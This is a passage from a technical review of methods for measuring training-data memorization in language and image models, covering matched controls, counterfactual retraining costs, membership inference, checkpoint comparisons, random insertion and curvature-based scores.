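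Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 control passages from articles dated 2024, after its training data ends. Each prompt had 50 tokens. Under greedy decoding every score is 0 or 1, so only one threshold makes sense. The certified rate is the number of reproduced controls plus one, divided by 5,001.

| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | Certified false-positive rate | Second figure as a share of the first |
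|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

About a quarter of the apparent extraction at 10 tokens would therefore be expected even in new text, but the comparison doesn't show which matches are predictable. At 50 tokens the false-positive rate is close to zero, and the 0.04% is due to a control that wasn't new text.

Short suffixes look even worse when the score is a generation probability. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needs a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, because so many new passages also score highly. A 50-token suffix needs a probability above only 0.0000089. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues estimate that 1.06% of the training passages are memorized when they use 10-token suffixes and 2.64% when they use 50-token ones, even though the 10-token test produced ten times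 as many greedy matches.

Truly new controls are hard to find because recent articles often reuse old text. A detailed check of the 5,000 controls for the 50-token test found that 12 contained text from the training data. At the strictest setting, where the highest-scoring control sets the threshold, removing those 12 raised the estimated memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Contaminated controls make the test more likely to miss memorized text, but badly matched controls can make it count predictable text as memorized. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates would be as new text, the threshold is too low. A good match may not exist. For example, there can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so an experimenter testing his stories would have to use new mysteries by other writers and report the substitution.

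### A book that is mostly memorized and mostly not extractable

For whole books, Cooper and colleagues used a different comparison. They paired each of four books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with a newer book by the same author, published after the training cutoff. As in the earlier study of copyrighted books in open-weight models, they moved a window through each book and calculated the probability of every 50-token suffix given the 50 tokens before it. They used the highest probability in the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

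Older text first had to be removed from the controls. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which a model could easily have memorized. The resulting probability thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. The table gives the share of each older book's text, measured in characters, that lies in at least one suffix with a probability above that book's threshold.

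| Book in the training data | Newer book used as control | Above the threshold | More than 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | Almost none | Almost none |

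The model also trained on *Killer Instinct*, but only one suffix from the book passed, so the method doesn't flag every book in the training data.

Most of this text is far too improbable to generate in practice. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues took 100,000 attempts as a realistic budget and required a 95% chance of success. Only 12.3% of the book met that standard word for word. Allowing up to five token edits raised the figure to at least 18.7%. A suffix needs a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to meet the standard, by the formula for repeated attempts. The threshold for memorization was 10⁻²¹, and more than half of the book falls between these two probabilities.

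The 68.5% figure is less reliable than the Wikipedia results. Neighbouring windows overlap, so they aren't thousands of independent controls, and the threshold has no certified false-positive rate. A newer book by the same author also controls for style better than for the older book's fame. Llama was presumably trained on summaries and reviews of *The Da Vinci Code*, which make its names and events easier to predict even without training on the novel itself.

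The table's last column gives some protection against this, because most of the text still passes when the threshold is 100,000 times higher. But one unusual name can account for much of that margin. If knowledge of the plot raises the probability of a surname from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, the whole suffix becomes 5,000 times as probable. Passages only slightly above the threshold are therefore weak evidence of memorization, unlike the 12.3% that the model would readily produce.

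### A definition based on short prompts

In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed another extraction test, which counts a text as memorized if some prompt with fewer tokens than the text makes the model produce the text under greedy decoding. The measure is the text's length divided by the length of the shortest prompt that works, so memorized texts score above 1. Such a prompt is too short to contain the whole text, which suggests that the model supplies the rest. A search program looks for the prompt by changing tokens to make the text more probable, and the result usually looks like gibberish.

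Cooper and colleagues tried this on two sports quotations with Llama 2 13B. For the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's well-known line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", they found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token sentence, a ratio of 1.21. For a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, they found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token sentence, a ratio of 1.05. This standard therefore counts Brunson's remark as memorized, although he made it long after the model's training ended.

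The experiment used a looser rule for success than the original definition. In 11 of 16 runs, Schwarzschild and colleagues' published code accepted prompts that didn't work under actual greedy decoding. Cooper and colleagues therefore required only that the sentence's tokens have an average probability (the geometric mean) of at least 0.9. A 23-token sentence can pass this test with an overall probability of just 9%. The Brunson result shows that a close variant of the definition can count new text as memorized, but it doesn't show that the original does.

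The Brunson prompt also contained several words from the sentence it was meant to elicit, while the Gretzky prompt contained none. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for reused words to the prompt's length. If each reused token added one token to that length, two would be enough to push Brunson's ratio below 1, and Gretzky's would stay at 1.21.

One matched control sentence can refute the claim that a ratio above 1 proves memorization, but it can't set a better threshold. With N = 1, the conformal test can't certify a false-positive rate below 50%. A usable version of the definition would need many recent quotations similar in length and style to the old ones, with the search run identically on both sets.

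### Comparing texts or comparing models

A matched comparison tests one model on different texts. The counterfactual test instead compares different models on the same text, as did the GPT-2 control in the GPT-Neo study, which gave the same prompts to a model trained on different data.

The matched comparison needs no retraining and applies to the model people actually use. But it measures how predictable texts of a certain kind are, and the text in question may be easier to predict than most of them. Suppose one in 2,000 new Wikipedia passages is a numbered list that any model can complete. Such lists hardly affect the false-positive rate for passages drawn at random. But if someone picks a numbered list from the training data because the model reproduced it, the certified rate doesn't apply, because the controls should be other numbered lists rather than random passages.

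The counterfactual test avoids this problem because it compares how well models trained with and without a text predict that same text. It would also separate knowledge of a famous plot from memory of the wording. Models trained without *The Da Vinci Code*, but with its reviews and summaries, would show how well a model can predict the novel from those alone. The experimenter would have to remove all copies of the novel and long quotations from it.

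The stricter score that Ghosh and colleagues propose, contextual memorization, uses the lowest OUT loss at any epoch as its baseline:

score = (lowest OUT loss − IN loss) / lowest OUT loss.

Memorization begins when the IN loss drops below the text's lowest OUT loss. Suppose a text's OUT loss falls to 1.25 and then rises to 2.0 as the model overfits to other texts, while the IN loss ends at 0.5. The contextual score is (1.25 − 0.5)/1.25, or 0.60. The counterfactual version of the formula uses the final OUT loss instead, which gives (2.0 − 0.5)/2.0, or 0.75.

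Ghosh and colleagues also tested a measure without any such baseline. They trained Mistral-7B on strings from artificial languages with known grammars and counted a string as memorized if its loss fell below a fixed cut-off of 0.2. This cut-off mostly measured how predictable each language was. At the epoch with the best performance on new strings, it found no memorization in a hard-to-predict language and nearly total memorization in an easy one. With either the counterfactual or the contextual baseline, nearly all strings counted as memorized in the hard language, but only a sizeable subset did in the easy one.

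Larger training sets had a similar effect. They lowered the loss on new strings, so more training strings passed the fixed cut-off, while counterfactual and contextual memorization decreased. The same could happen with natural text, where a better model may complete more of its training data simply because it predicts all text better.

The next table applies the four baselines to three texts from the toy example. The verdicts follow from the definitions, not from an experiment. For matched text, the controls are assumed to be other random codes, a newly written licence and other counting sequences.

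| Baseline | Random code in one document | Licence with thousands of copies | Counting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (basic extraction) | Memorized | Memorized | Memorized |
| Average OUT model (counterfactual) | Memorized | Not memorized | Not memorized |
| Best OUT performance (contextual) | Memorized | Not memorized | Not memorized |
| Matched text | Memorized | Memorized | Not memorized |

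Of the four baselines, only matched text filters out the counting sequence and still counts the licence as memorized. It does better here than the usual OUT models because Cooper and colleagues count a text as part of the training data if any near-duplicate of it is there, while those models lack only one copy. OUT models trained without any copy of the licence should give the same result as matched text.

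### Why copyright disputes turn on reproduction

Copyright protects the wording of a work, so a dispute will probably depend on whether a model can output that wording. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, illustrates the usual argument with The New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft. Someone prompts the model with the first half of an article, the model outputs the second half word for word, and the publisher concludes that the developer trained on the article. A counterfactual score for the publisher's own page would help little, since it could be close to zero just because other sites had copied the article.

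The argument still needs a baseline, because a match that any competent model would produce is poor evidence of copying. Cooper and colleagues warn that people who cite extraction research in legal claims don't always check whether the evidence comes from a valid procedure, or whether it supports the full claim. With *The Da Vinci Code*, for instance, a claim that users can realistically obtain the text word for word would have to rest on the 12.3% figure, because the 68.5% figure could support only a claim about what the model has retained.

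## The computing cost and access each test needs

Few people could afford to run the counterfactual test on a large language model. A rough calculation for a hypothetical model with 7 billion parameters, trained once on 2 trillion tokens, illustrates the cost.

### Counting operations

Computation is usually measured by the number of additions and multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates that training takes about 6 of these operations per parameter for every token. Scoring, which means running the trained model over a text to get its predictions, takes about 2.

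*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains where these numbers come from. In the forward pass, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which makes 2 operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters. It has two parts that each take about as much computation as the forward pass, so it adds another 4 operations.

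The rule ignores the computation that relates each token to earlier ones in its context. In a standard design, this increases the total by a fraction roughly equal to the context length divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token). With a context of 4,096 tokens and a width of 4,096, the increase is about 8%, which hardly matters here. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses the factor of 6 and includes the extra term.

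One full training run therefore costs

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations.

The other rows in the table use the design of Zhang and colleagues, in which 400 models each train on a random quarter of the data. These rows also use a typical extraction sample of 50,000 sequences.

| Task | Operations | Full training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Train one model on the whole corpus | 8.4 × 10²² | 1 |
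| Train 400 models on a quarter of the corpus each | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 100 |
| Score 50,000 sequences of 100 tokens with one model | 7 × 10¹⁶ | Less than a millionth |
| Score the whole corpus with one model | 2.8 × 10²² | 1/3 |
| Score the whole corpus with all 400 models | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 133 |

Training the 400 models costs about 120 million times as much as scoring the sample.

A training run reported in *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) can be used to convert these operations into time. Training a model with about 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens took 7,620 processor-hours on A100s, a common type of graphics processor. At that speed, one full run of the hypothetical model would take about 128,000 processor-hours, and the 400 smaller runs would take 12.8 million. With 1,000 processors, the full run would take a little over five days and the 400 runs about a year and a half.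 A single processor could score the sample in about six minutes.

### A fixed cost and a cost per text

Nearly all the computation in a counterfactual test goes into training the models. Scoring the 50,000 sequences with all 400 models takes 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/300,000 of the number used in training. Getting a score for one document takes almost as much computation as getting 50,000 scores, because the models must be trained either way. Sharing models between examples makes the number of training runs depend on the desired precision rather than the size of the dataset.

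Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, used the direct method, which requires separate models for each text. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each to study three passages of 194 tokens. For each of eight random seeds, one model saw none of the passages and three models each saw a different passage, in a single row of a single batch. Each run took 9.8 hours, so the eight runs for each passage took about 78 hours, excluding the shared baseline. Doing the same for the 2.1 million documents in one of Zhang and colleagues' collections would take nearly 19,000 years of machine time.

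Even then, the result can be inconclusive. Fifty training steps after the exposure, the loss on the two passages of ordinary prose was lower by 0.039 and 0.044 than in models that had seen the other passage instead. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either difference. They would probably have detected an effect of the original size for the first passage. For the second, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.079 or more, so part of the effect may have survived.

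Scoring can take more compute than training if the experimenter wants a score for every text in the corpus. In the hypothetical example, each model trains on a quarter of the tokens at 6 operations per parameter, which averages 1.5 per token of the whole corpus, while scoring takes 2. In general, scoring everything takes 1/(3re) times as much compute as training, where r is the inclusion rate and e is the number of epochs. At an inclusion rate of 25%, this ratio is 4/3 with one epoch and 1/45 with the 60 epochs that Zhang and colleagues used.

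In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) estimate that training 127 smaller models (about 1 billion parameters each) for one epoch, each on half of a text collection, takes 932 processor-hours in total. Scoring the whole collection with one model takes an estimated 4.9 processor-hours. Their total for the attack includes only the training. Scoring the collection with all 127 models would add about 620 processor-hours.

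An experimenter can reduce the fixed compute by training fewer models. *TRAP* (2026) points out that two models trained on opposite random halves of a dataset give an unbiased estimate of every text's counterfactual score at an inclusion rate of 50%. For the hypothetical model, training both would take as much compute as one full training run. But the estimate is noisy, because it depends on one split and two training runs. If accuracy on a document varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.03, as in the earlier example for small language models, the error of a single pair is about 0.04, compared with 0.0035 for 400 models.

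Testing for extraction takes almost no upfront computation for someone who already has the model. The total computation grows with the number of texts, prompts and samples. If the test uses exact matching and greedy decoding, one forward pass shows whether the model ranks every token of the suffix first, so the model doesn't have to generate any text.

Generating text takes about as many operations per token as scoring existing text, but it is much slower because the model must produce tokens one at a time. In the GPT-Neo study, Carlini and colleagues could generate about one 100-token output per second with the 6-billion-parameter model on a V100, an older graphics processor. They estimated that testing the full 800-gigabyte training set would take more than 30 processor-years. Testing a sample of about 50,000 sequences took a few hours. At one output per second, the sample would take about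 14 hours on a single processor, so they presumably used several.

For comparison, one scoring pass over the hypothetical corpus, which is about six times as large as theirs, would take roughly five A100-years at the speed of the Hubble training run. Some of that advantage comes from newer hardware, but much comes from processing many tokens at once.

Extraction can also require a lot of computation. Estimating a near-verbatim probability of 0.001 by sampling takes about 100,000 outputs per text. For 50,000 sequences, that raises the total from 7 × 10¹⁶ operations to as much as 7 × 10²¹, or a twelfth of a training run. Searching with random prompts, as Nasr and colleagues did, would take about a twentieth of the computation of a training run for 300 billion generated tokens, and as much as a full run for about 6 trillion.

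### The largest retraining experiments

The largest collections of IN and OUT language models come from research on membership inference, or working out whether a text was in a model's training data. The attack that Hayes and colleagues used in their 2025 study works like this:

1. Train many "reference models" on random halves of a text collection, so that each text has both IN and OUT models.
2. Compute the text's loss under every reference model. Fit one bell curve to the IN losses and another to the OUT losses.
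3. Compute the text's loss under the model being attacked, and divide its probability under the IN curve by its probability under the OUT curve. A high ratio suggests that the model trained on the text.

Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models per attack, so each text had about 64 models trained with it and 64 trained without it. Their largest models each had about 1 billion parameters and were trained on 20.4 billion tokens. By the rule above, training 128 such models takes about 1.6 × 10²² operations, a fifth of the computation for one training run of the hypothetical model.

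The researchers chose 128 reference models after testing different numbers on a smaller model. Increasing the number from 8 to 64 improved the attack's overall score by 7.6%, but increasing it from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%. The same losses could also be used to calculate counterfactual scores for all the texts, although the study focuses on how well the attack works.

Other researchers have trained larger models but far fewer of them. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies, test questions and other material inserted. The project, including further models, took about 200,000 A100-hours. The 400 runs in the hypothetical example would take 64 times as many.

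With one model of each kind, the result for any single text is noisy. But Wei and colleagues could measure average effects precisely because they randomly assigned the texts to be inserted between 0 and 256 times, generally with more than 1,000 texts at the lowest counts. They found, for instance, that models memorized a text less when the same number of copies was spread through a larger corpus.

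In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the computation by repeating only the end of a training run. OLMo 2 1B had trained on 4 trillion tokens before a final stage of 50 billion. The researchers repeated that stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.2% of the segments with new documents. The developer's released model served as the OUT model, so they had to train only one model.

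They chose the new documents from 7,814 matched pairs, using a coin flip to decide which document in each pair to insert. The documents left out were an essential control, because training on new arXiv papers also made other arXiv papers more predictable, raising their average log-probability per token by 0.042. Training on a particular paper raised its own average by only a further 0.023. Anyone comparing the two models on the inserted papers alone would therefore have mistaken an effect that came mostly from training on similar papers for memorization. Random subsets largely avoid this problem, because IN and OUT models train on about the same amount of related text.

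| Study | Parameters | Training data per model | Models with / without a given text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speck and Shepard | 124 million | 2.5 billion tokens | 8 / 24 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 112 million | About 524,000 documents, 60 epochs | About 100 / 300 |
| Hayes and colleagues, largest models | 1 billion | 20.4 billion tokens | About 64 / 64 |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion shared | 1 / 1 |
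| Wei and colleagues, largest models | 8 billion | 500 billion tokens | 1 / 1 |

The compute needed for retraining depends on the size of the training set as well as the size of the model. Ghosh and colleagues could train Mistral-7B with and without single strings because their artificial languages needed only small training sets. They still say that retraining for each string takes a lot of compute, and they used an approximation that needs less for most of their experiments.

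### Access to data, code and models

A large computing budget isn't enough if the developer has kept the training data or the recipe secret.

| Test | Training data | Training code and settings | Access to the model | Way to verify the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | All of it, with the ability to remove single texts | Yes | Predictions of the retrained models; no access to the original | A record of each model's training texts and a search for near-duplicates |
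| Discoverable extraction with greedy decoding | Only the texts under test | No | Text output and control over decoding | The true suffix |
| Generation probability | Only the texts under test | No | Weights, or the probabilities of chosen tokens | The true suffix |
| Extraction with an outsider's prompts | None for prompting | No | Text output | A search of the training data, or the developer's help |
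| Comparison with matched non-training text | The texts under test and newer texts of the same kind | No | As for the extraction test it supplements | A search for old text in the newer texts |

Banaei and colleagues needed unusually complete access. They started from a released checkpoint that included the optimizer state, the running statistics the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. They also had the official settings and could reconstruct the order of the data. To make sure the new documents weren't already in the training data, they searched all 8.3 tebibytes of it for shared passages of at least 40 words and replaced 156 candidates.

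The test can work without the exact OUT model, though it may need more documents. Banaei and colleagues calculated how many matched pairs of documents they would need for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. They would need 13 pairs with the exact OUT model, 14 with a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with only the checkpoint from before the final stage. Not knowing the exact order therefore makes little difference. Single documents are still hard to identify. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their main test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents, even with the exact OUT model.

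Extraction requires much less access, but checking the output of any prompt that doesn't come from the training data means searching all of that data. Wei and colleagues built a searchable index of their training data to find existing copies of the texts they planned to insert, and removed 7,540 documents as a result. Carlini and colleagues searched all of GPT-Neo's training data for outputs in only one experiment, because the search took too much computation to use in the others.

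## Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Testing a single trained model measures how well it predicts a text it trained on, but not how well it would have predicted that text without training on it. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the latter with one or two models instead of training hundreds.

Such shortcuts can fail badly. Feldman and Zhang missed nearly all the memorized images when they retrained only the last layer of a network. A substitute's accuracy therefore depends on the assumption that replaces the retrained models, and researchers have compared few substitutes directly with real leave-out scores.

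### Saved checkpoints

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If a text appears only once in the training data, any checkpoint saved before the model reaches it has not trained on it. But simply comparing checkpoints from before and after the text would exaggerate memorization, because the later checkpoint is better at predicting text in general.

Lesci and colleagues correct for this with difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. It has four steps:

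1. Take a group of texts that the model trained on at about the same point, and a group of validation texts that it never trained on.
2. Compute each group's average log-probability at the last checkpoint before the model trained on the first group.
3. Compute both averages again at a later checkpoint.
4. Subtract the change in the validation texts from the change in the training texts.

In symbols, the estimate is

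τ(g, c) = [Y(g, c) − Y(g, g − 1)] − [Y(∞, c) − Y(∞, g − 1)],

where Y(g, c) is the average at checkpoint c for the texts used at step g, and ∞ stands for the validation texts. A made-up example:

| Average log-probability per token | Before | At the end of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts trained on at step 40,000 | −2.50 | −2.25 | +0.25 |
| Validation texts | −2.60 | −2.40 | +0.20 |

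The model would presumably have improved by 0.20 on the training texts even without training on them, so the estimate of memorization is 0.05. Comparing only the final values would give 0.15, because these texts were easier from the start.

The method assumes that, without training on the group, the model's average performance on it would have changed by the same amount as on the validation texts. Econometricians call this assumption parallel trends. It allows the two groups to differ in difficulty. The assumption is safe when the developer shuffles all the data and sets aside the validation texts at random. It is much less safe if, for example, the last stage of training is mostly mathematics and the validation texts are ordinary web pages. The model would then get better at all mathematical text, and the method would count that improvement as memorization.

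Parallel trends can hold on average for a group without holding for each text in it. Without training on either text, the model might have improved by 0.10 on one and 0.30 on another, and the checkpoints can't show which text is which. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.05, their average over 100 texts has a standard error of only 0.005, but an effect of 0.05 on a single text is no larger than the noise. A group average of 0.05 also doesn't show how memorization is distributed, because every text might have gained 0.05, or one in twenty might have gained 1.00 and the rest nothing.

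For the Pythia models, Lesci and colleagues sampled 100 sequences from each stretch of 1,000 training steps, along with 2,000 validation sequences, and scored them all at 96 checkpoints. The scoring takes about 0.5% of the computation of the models' first pass over the data, by the usual rule for counting operations. The estimates describe the released models, not an average over many training runs.

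Every group of texts showed some memorization right after the model trained on it, and the effect was larger when the learning rate was high. For many groups, no significant effect remained at the end of the first pass. In the larger models, the average effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on a text.

Lesci and colleagues support their method with a proof that its estimate is correct on average if its assumptions hold, rather than with a comparison to retrained models. The method requires checkpoints and a record of the data order, which few developers release.

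### Random insertion

Researchers who study a finished model have trouble separating the causes of memorization. Wei and colleagues give the example of a sentence that a model may have memorized because it is simple or because it occurred many times. Text with thousands of copies on the web, such as a licence or a slogan, also differs in many other ways from text with only one copy.

Random insertion avoids the problem by choosing at random which texts the model trains on. For the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues inserted most texts a random number of times, from 0 to 256. They placed each copy between two existing documents and made sure no copy was split. The inserted material came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training set of 100 billion tokens.

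Random insertion works like a randomized drug trial. Chance alone decides which texts the model trains on and which are left out, so the two groups should be equally predictable on average, apart from the effect of training. The method needs only one training run because it compares different texts under the same model, as a comparison with matched non-training text does.

Suppose an experimenter inserts 1,000 texts once each and leaves out another 1,000, and the loss varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between the two groups' average losses then has a standard error of about 0.022. A single run could just detect an average effect of 0.05, but it couldn't identify which inserted texts were responsible.

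The comparison assumes that the inserted texts don't affect one another. If training on one test question helped the model with a question that was left out, the measured difference between the two would be too small. Wei and colleagues checked for effects between different kinds of material by training three more models with 1 billion parameters, which received only the copyright-related material, only the private information and only the test questions, respectively. Each behaved like the full model on its own kind of material. This suggests that the categories don't affect one another, but it doesn't rule out effects between individual texts.

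Bordt and Pawelczyk extended the approach to ten experiments in one training run. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk propose checking for interactions between the experiments before the main run, by continuing to train an existing checkpoint on the experiments' data. They found the interactions negligible. Their run reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, each of which had used its own training runs.

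Timing experiments on Hubble models with 1 billion parameters support the checkpoint method. The final model showed no detectable memorization of texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, but it memorized texts inserted only in the last quarter more strongly than texts spread over the whole run. Lesci and colleagues had earlier found stronger memorization of late text in Pythia, using a different assumption.

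In the Hubble models, the number of copies needed to detect a difference between inserted and left-out texts also depends on the measure. For Wikipedia passages in an 8-billion-parameter model, the difference in loss was already significant at 4 copies, while a test for word-for-word reproduction showed a difference only at 16.

The causal comparison covers only the inserted texts, because only their frequency in the training data was randomized. The results extend to ordinary web pages only by analogy, and the analogy is imperfect because Wei and colleagues first removed existing copies of their texts, whereas a real page may have any number of copies and altered versions. Random insertion also has to happen before or during training, so researchers cannot use it to examine a finished model.

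### A single pair of models

Training two models on opposite random halves of a dataset gives an unbiased but noisy counterfactual score and takes about as much compute as one full training run. The method assumes only that both models train in the same way, and it needs no assumptions about trends or other texts. *TRAP* defines a text's score as its average log-probability per token under the model that trained on it, minus the same average under the model that didn't. If the first model gives each digit of a phone number a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.1, the score is log(0.5/0.1), or about 1.61.

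Noise makes a single pair a poor way to rank individual texts, but the pair can still reveal large average effects. *TRAP* examined a 160-million-parameter Pythia model further trained on invented job applications, each with its own secret codes. Across 35 combinations of task difficulty and dataset size, the average score on the codes was 0.84 at the checkpoint with the best validation loss and 4.03 after longer training. Training on an application therefore typically made each token of its codes 2.3 times as probable at that checkpoint and 56 times as probable after longer training.

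*TRAP* also uses the token-by-token difference as a training penalty, to keep a model from outperforming its partner by too much. The penalized model and its partner then train differently, so the difference between them is no longer an unbiased estimate of counterfactual memorization.

### The déjà vu tests

Image-representation models turn pictures into lists of numbers, and they often learn to do so without labels, so label memorization doesn't apply to them. Meehan and colleagues proposed the déjà vu test for such models in 2023. The experimenter crops a patch of background, such as water, from a training image and tries to predict the image's main object from the model's representation of that patch. If the prediction "black swan" is correct, the model may have memorized the picture, or it may have learned that such water usually appears with black swans.

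The original test separates the two explanations by comparing two models trained on different parts of the dataset. An image counts as memorized if the object can be predicted from the representation of the model trained on that image, but not from the other model's. This comparison is impossible for a released model if its developer trained it on all the available data.

*Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2024) replaces the second model with a simpler predictor. One version is an ordinary classifier trained to name the object from the background. Another detects the things in the background and combines statistics on how often each appears with each kind of object. Both rely on the assumption that the predictor learns general links between backgrounds and objects about as well as a second representation model would. An experimenter trains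 the predictor once per dataset and can then use it to test any number of released models.

The one-model and two-model tests gave similar totals for models trained on ImageNet. For CLIP models, the two-model test gave 0.06 on both summary measures, and the one-model test gave 0.07 and 0.06.

Agreement on individual images was much worse. The different reference models agreed on only about 40% of images when predicting the object from the background. But the three reference models used for the two-model test also agreed on only about 40%, so the original method already had much of this disagreement. Both tests are more reliable for estimating how much a model memorizes than for identifying which images it memorized.

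Neither version measures quite the same thing as a leave-out score. Kokhlikyan and colleagues point out that an image can count as memorized under the déjà vu definition but not under Feldman's, or vice versa. They expect the two definitions to give similar overall rates in models that generalize well.

Measures of memorization sometimes disagree even on averages. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compared the déjà vu test with its own score, which it computes for each image separately. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, scored much higher than other models on the déjà vu test but lower on the per-image score. The paper suggests that filling in hidden parts creates strong links between background fragments and objects, which the déjà vu test picks up.

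### Random prefixes as a baseline

A trained language model can also supply its own baseline. Tiwari and colleagues compare the generation probability of a suffix s after its true prefix p with its average probability after random prefixes q from the training data:

ratio = P(s | p) / P̂(s), where P̂(s) = [P(s | q₁) + … + P(s | q₅₀₀₀)] / 5,000.

If "John Doe" is likely after "The murder was committed by" but also fairly likely after unrelated text, the ratio is low and the name is probably just common. A high ratio means the suffix depends strongly on its prefix. The researchers call a text prior-aware memorized if the ratio and the suffix's probability after the true prefix each exceed a threshold.

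The method needs no retraining. For the hypothetical model with 7 billion parameters, computing 5,000 probabilities, each over 100 tokens, would take about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations, less than a ten-millionth of the operations in a training run.

Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against real leave-out scores for the 50 Wikipedia passages described earlier, whose suffixes were names ranging from very common to unique. The log of the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with the leave-out score and a rank correlation of 0.65. With only 50 passages, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.83.

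Part of the correlation also comes from how the scores are calculated. Both take the log-probability of the suffix after its true prefix, in the model trained on all the data, and subtract a baseline. Because they share that first term, they would tend to be correlated even if their baselines were unrelated, so the figure of 0.71 is weaker support than it seems. Tiwari and colleagues recommend the ratio for ranking texts, not as a replacement for the leave-out score.

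The method assumes that any suffix a model could predict without having trained on the text will also be fairly likely after unrelated prefixes. The assumption holds for common names but fails for text that follows logically from its prefix. The numbers "5, 6, 7, 8" are unlikely after a random passage but almost certain after "1, 2, 3, 4". The ratio is high, so the method counts the sequence as memorized even though its leave-out score is zero.

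Duplicated text causes a different disagreement. The next line of a software licence is also improbable after a random passage, so a licence with thousands of copies should pass the ratio test. That result is arguably right, but leaving out a single copy would give the opposite result.

Tiwari and colleagues then applied the test to OPT and Llama models. For the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that would count as memorized under a probability threshold alone failed the new criterion. The share was highest for four-token names, and many of the names that failed were those of politicians, celebrities and countries.

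This result is stronger evidence about lenient extraction tests than about extraction in general. A four-token name initially counted as memorized at a probability of only 1%, and a 50-token suffix at 0.01%. The researchers also used judgement to choose the threshold for the ratio, setting it to the average for suffixes known to be easy to predict. This choice does not guarantee any particular error rate.

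More surprisingly, about 40% of 1,000 sequences that each occur exactly once in the Pile failed with 50-token suffixes. Tiwari and colleagues take this to mean that the model could produce the failed sequences from common patterns. Near-duplicates may be part of the reason, because a sequence that occurs exactly once can still have many of them.

### Loss and curvature during training

An image classifier's training run itself contains useful information. The network usually learns typical images early and odd or mislabelled ones late. Until it has fitted an odd image, its loss on that image is high, much as an OUT model's would be.

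Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, turn this into a score by adding up an image's loss over the whole of training:

CSL(i) = ℓ(w₀, zᵢ) + ℓ(w₁, zᵢ) + … ,

where ℓ(wₜ, zᵢ) is the loss on image i with the network's parameters at step t. An image that the network learns in the first few epochs collects little loss, while one that it keeps getting wrong for most of training collects a lot.

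Training already computes these losses, so the score takes almost no extra computation. Ravikumar and colleagues report that it takes four orders of magnitude less computation than the scores of Feldman and Zhang, and that the two are very similar. They also prove, under standard assumptions about training, that the average cumulative loss of a group of images sets an upper limit on its average memorization, so a group with low cumulative loss can't be heavily memorized on average. The proof gives no guarantee for single images, and a high cumulative loss does not show that an image is memorized.

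Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, used the shape of the loss around an image. To fit an exception, a network has to bend its output sharply near that image. They measure this by nudging every pixel slightly up or down at random and calculating how much the gradient changes. (The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel.) In symbols,

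curvature(x) = average of ‖∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)‖²,

where v is a random direction and h the size of the nudge. The average covers several directions and all the epochs of one training run. This takes extra computation, and Ravikumar and colleagues estimate that it costs about 14 times as much as their own score.

Garg and colleagues compared curvature with Feldman and Zhang's published scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. They trained networks with and without weight decay, which penalizes large parameters.

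| Cosine similarity | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, all training images | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorized | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet, all training images | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet, 50,000 most memorized | 0.87 | 0.82 |

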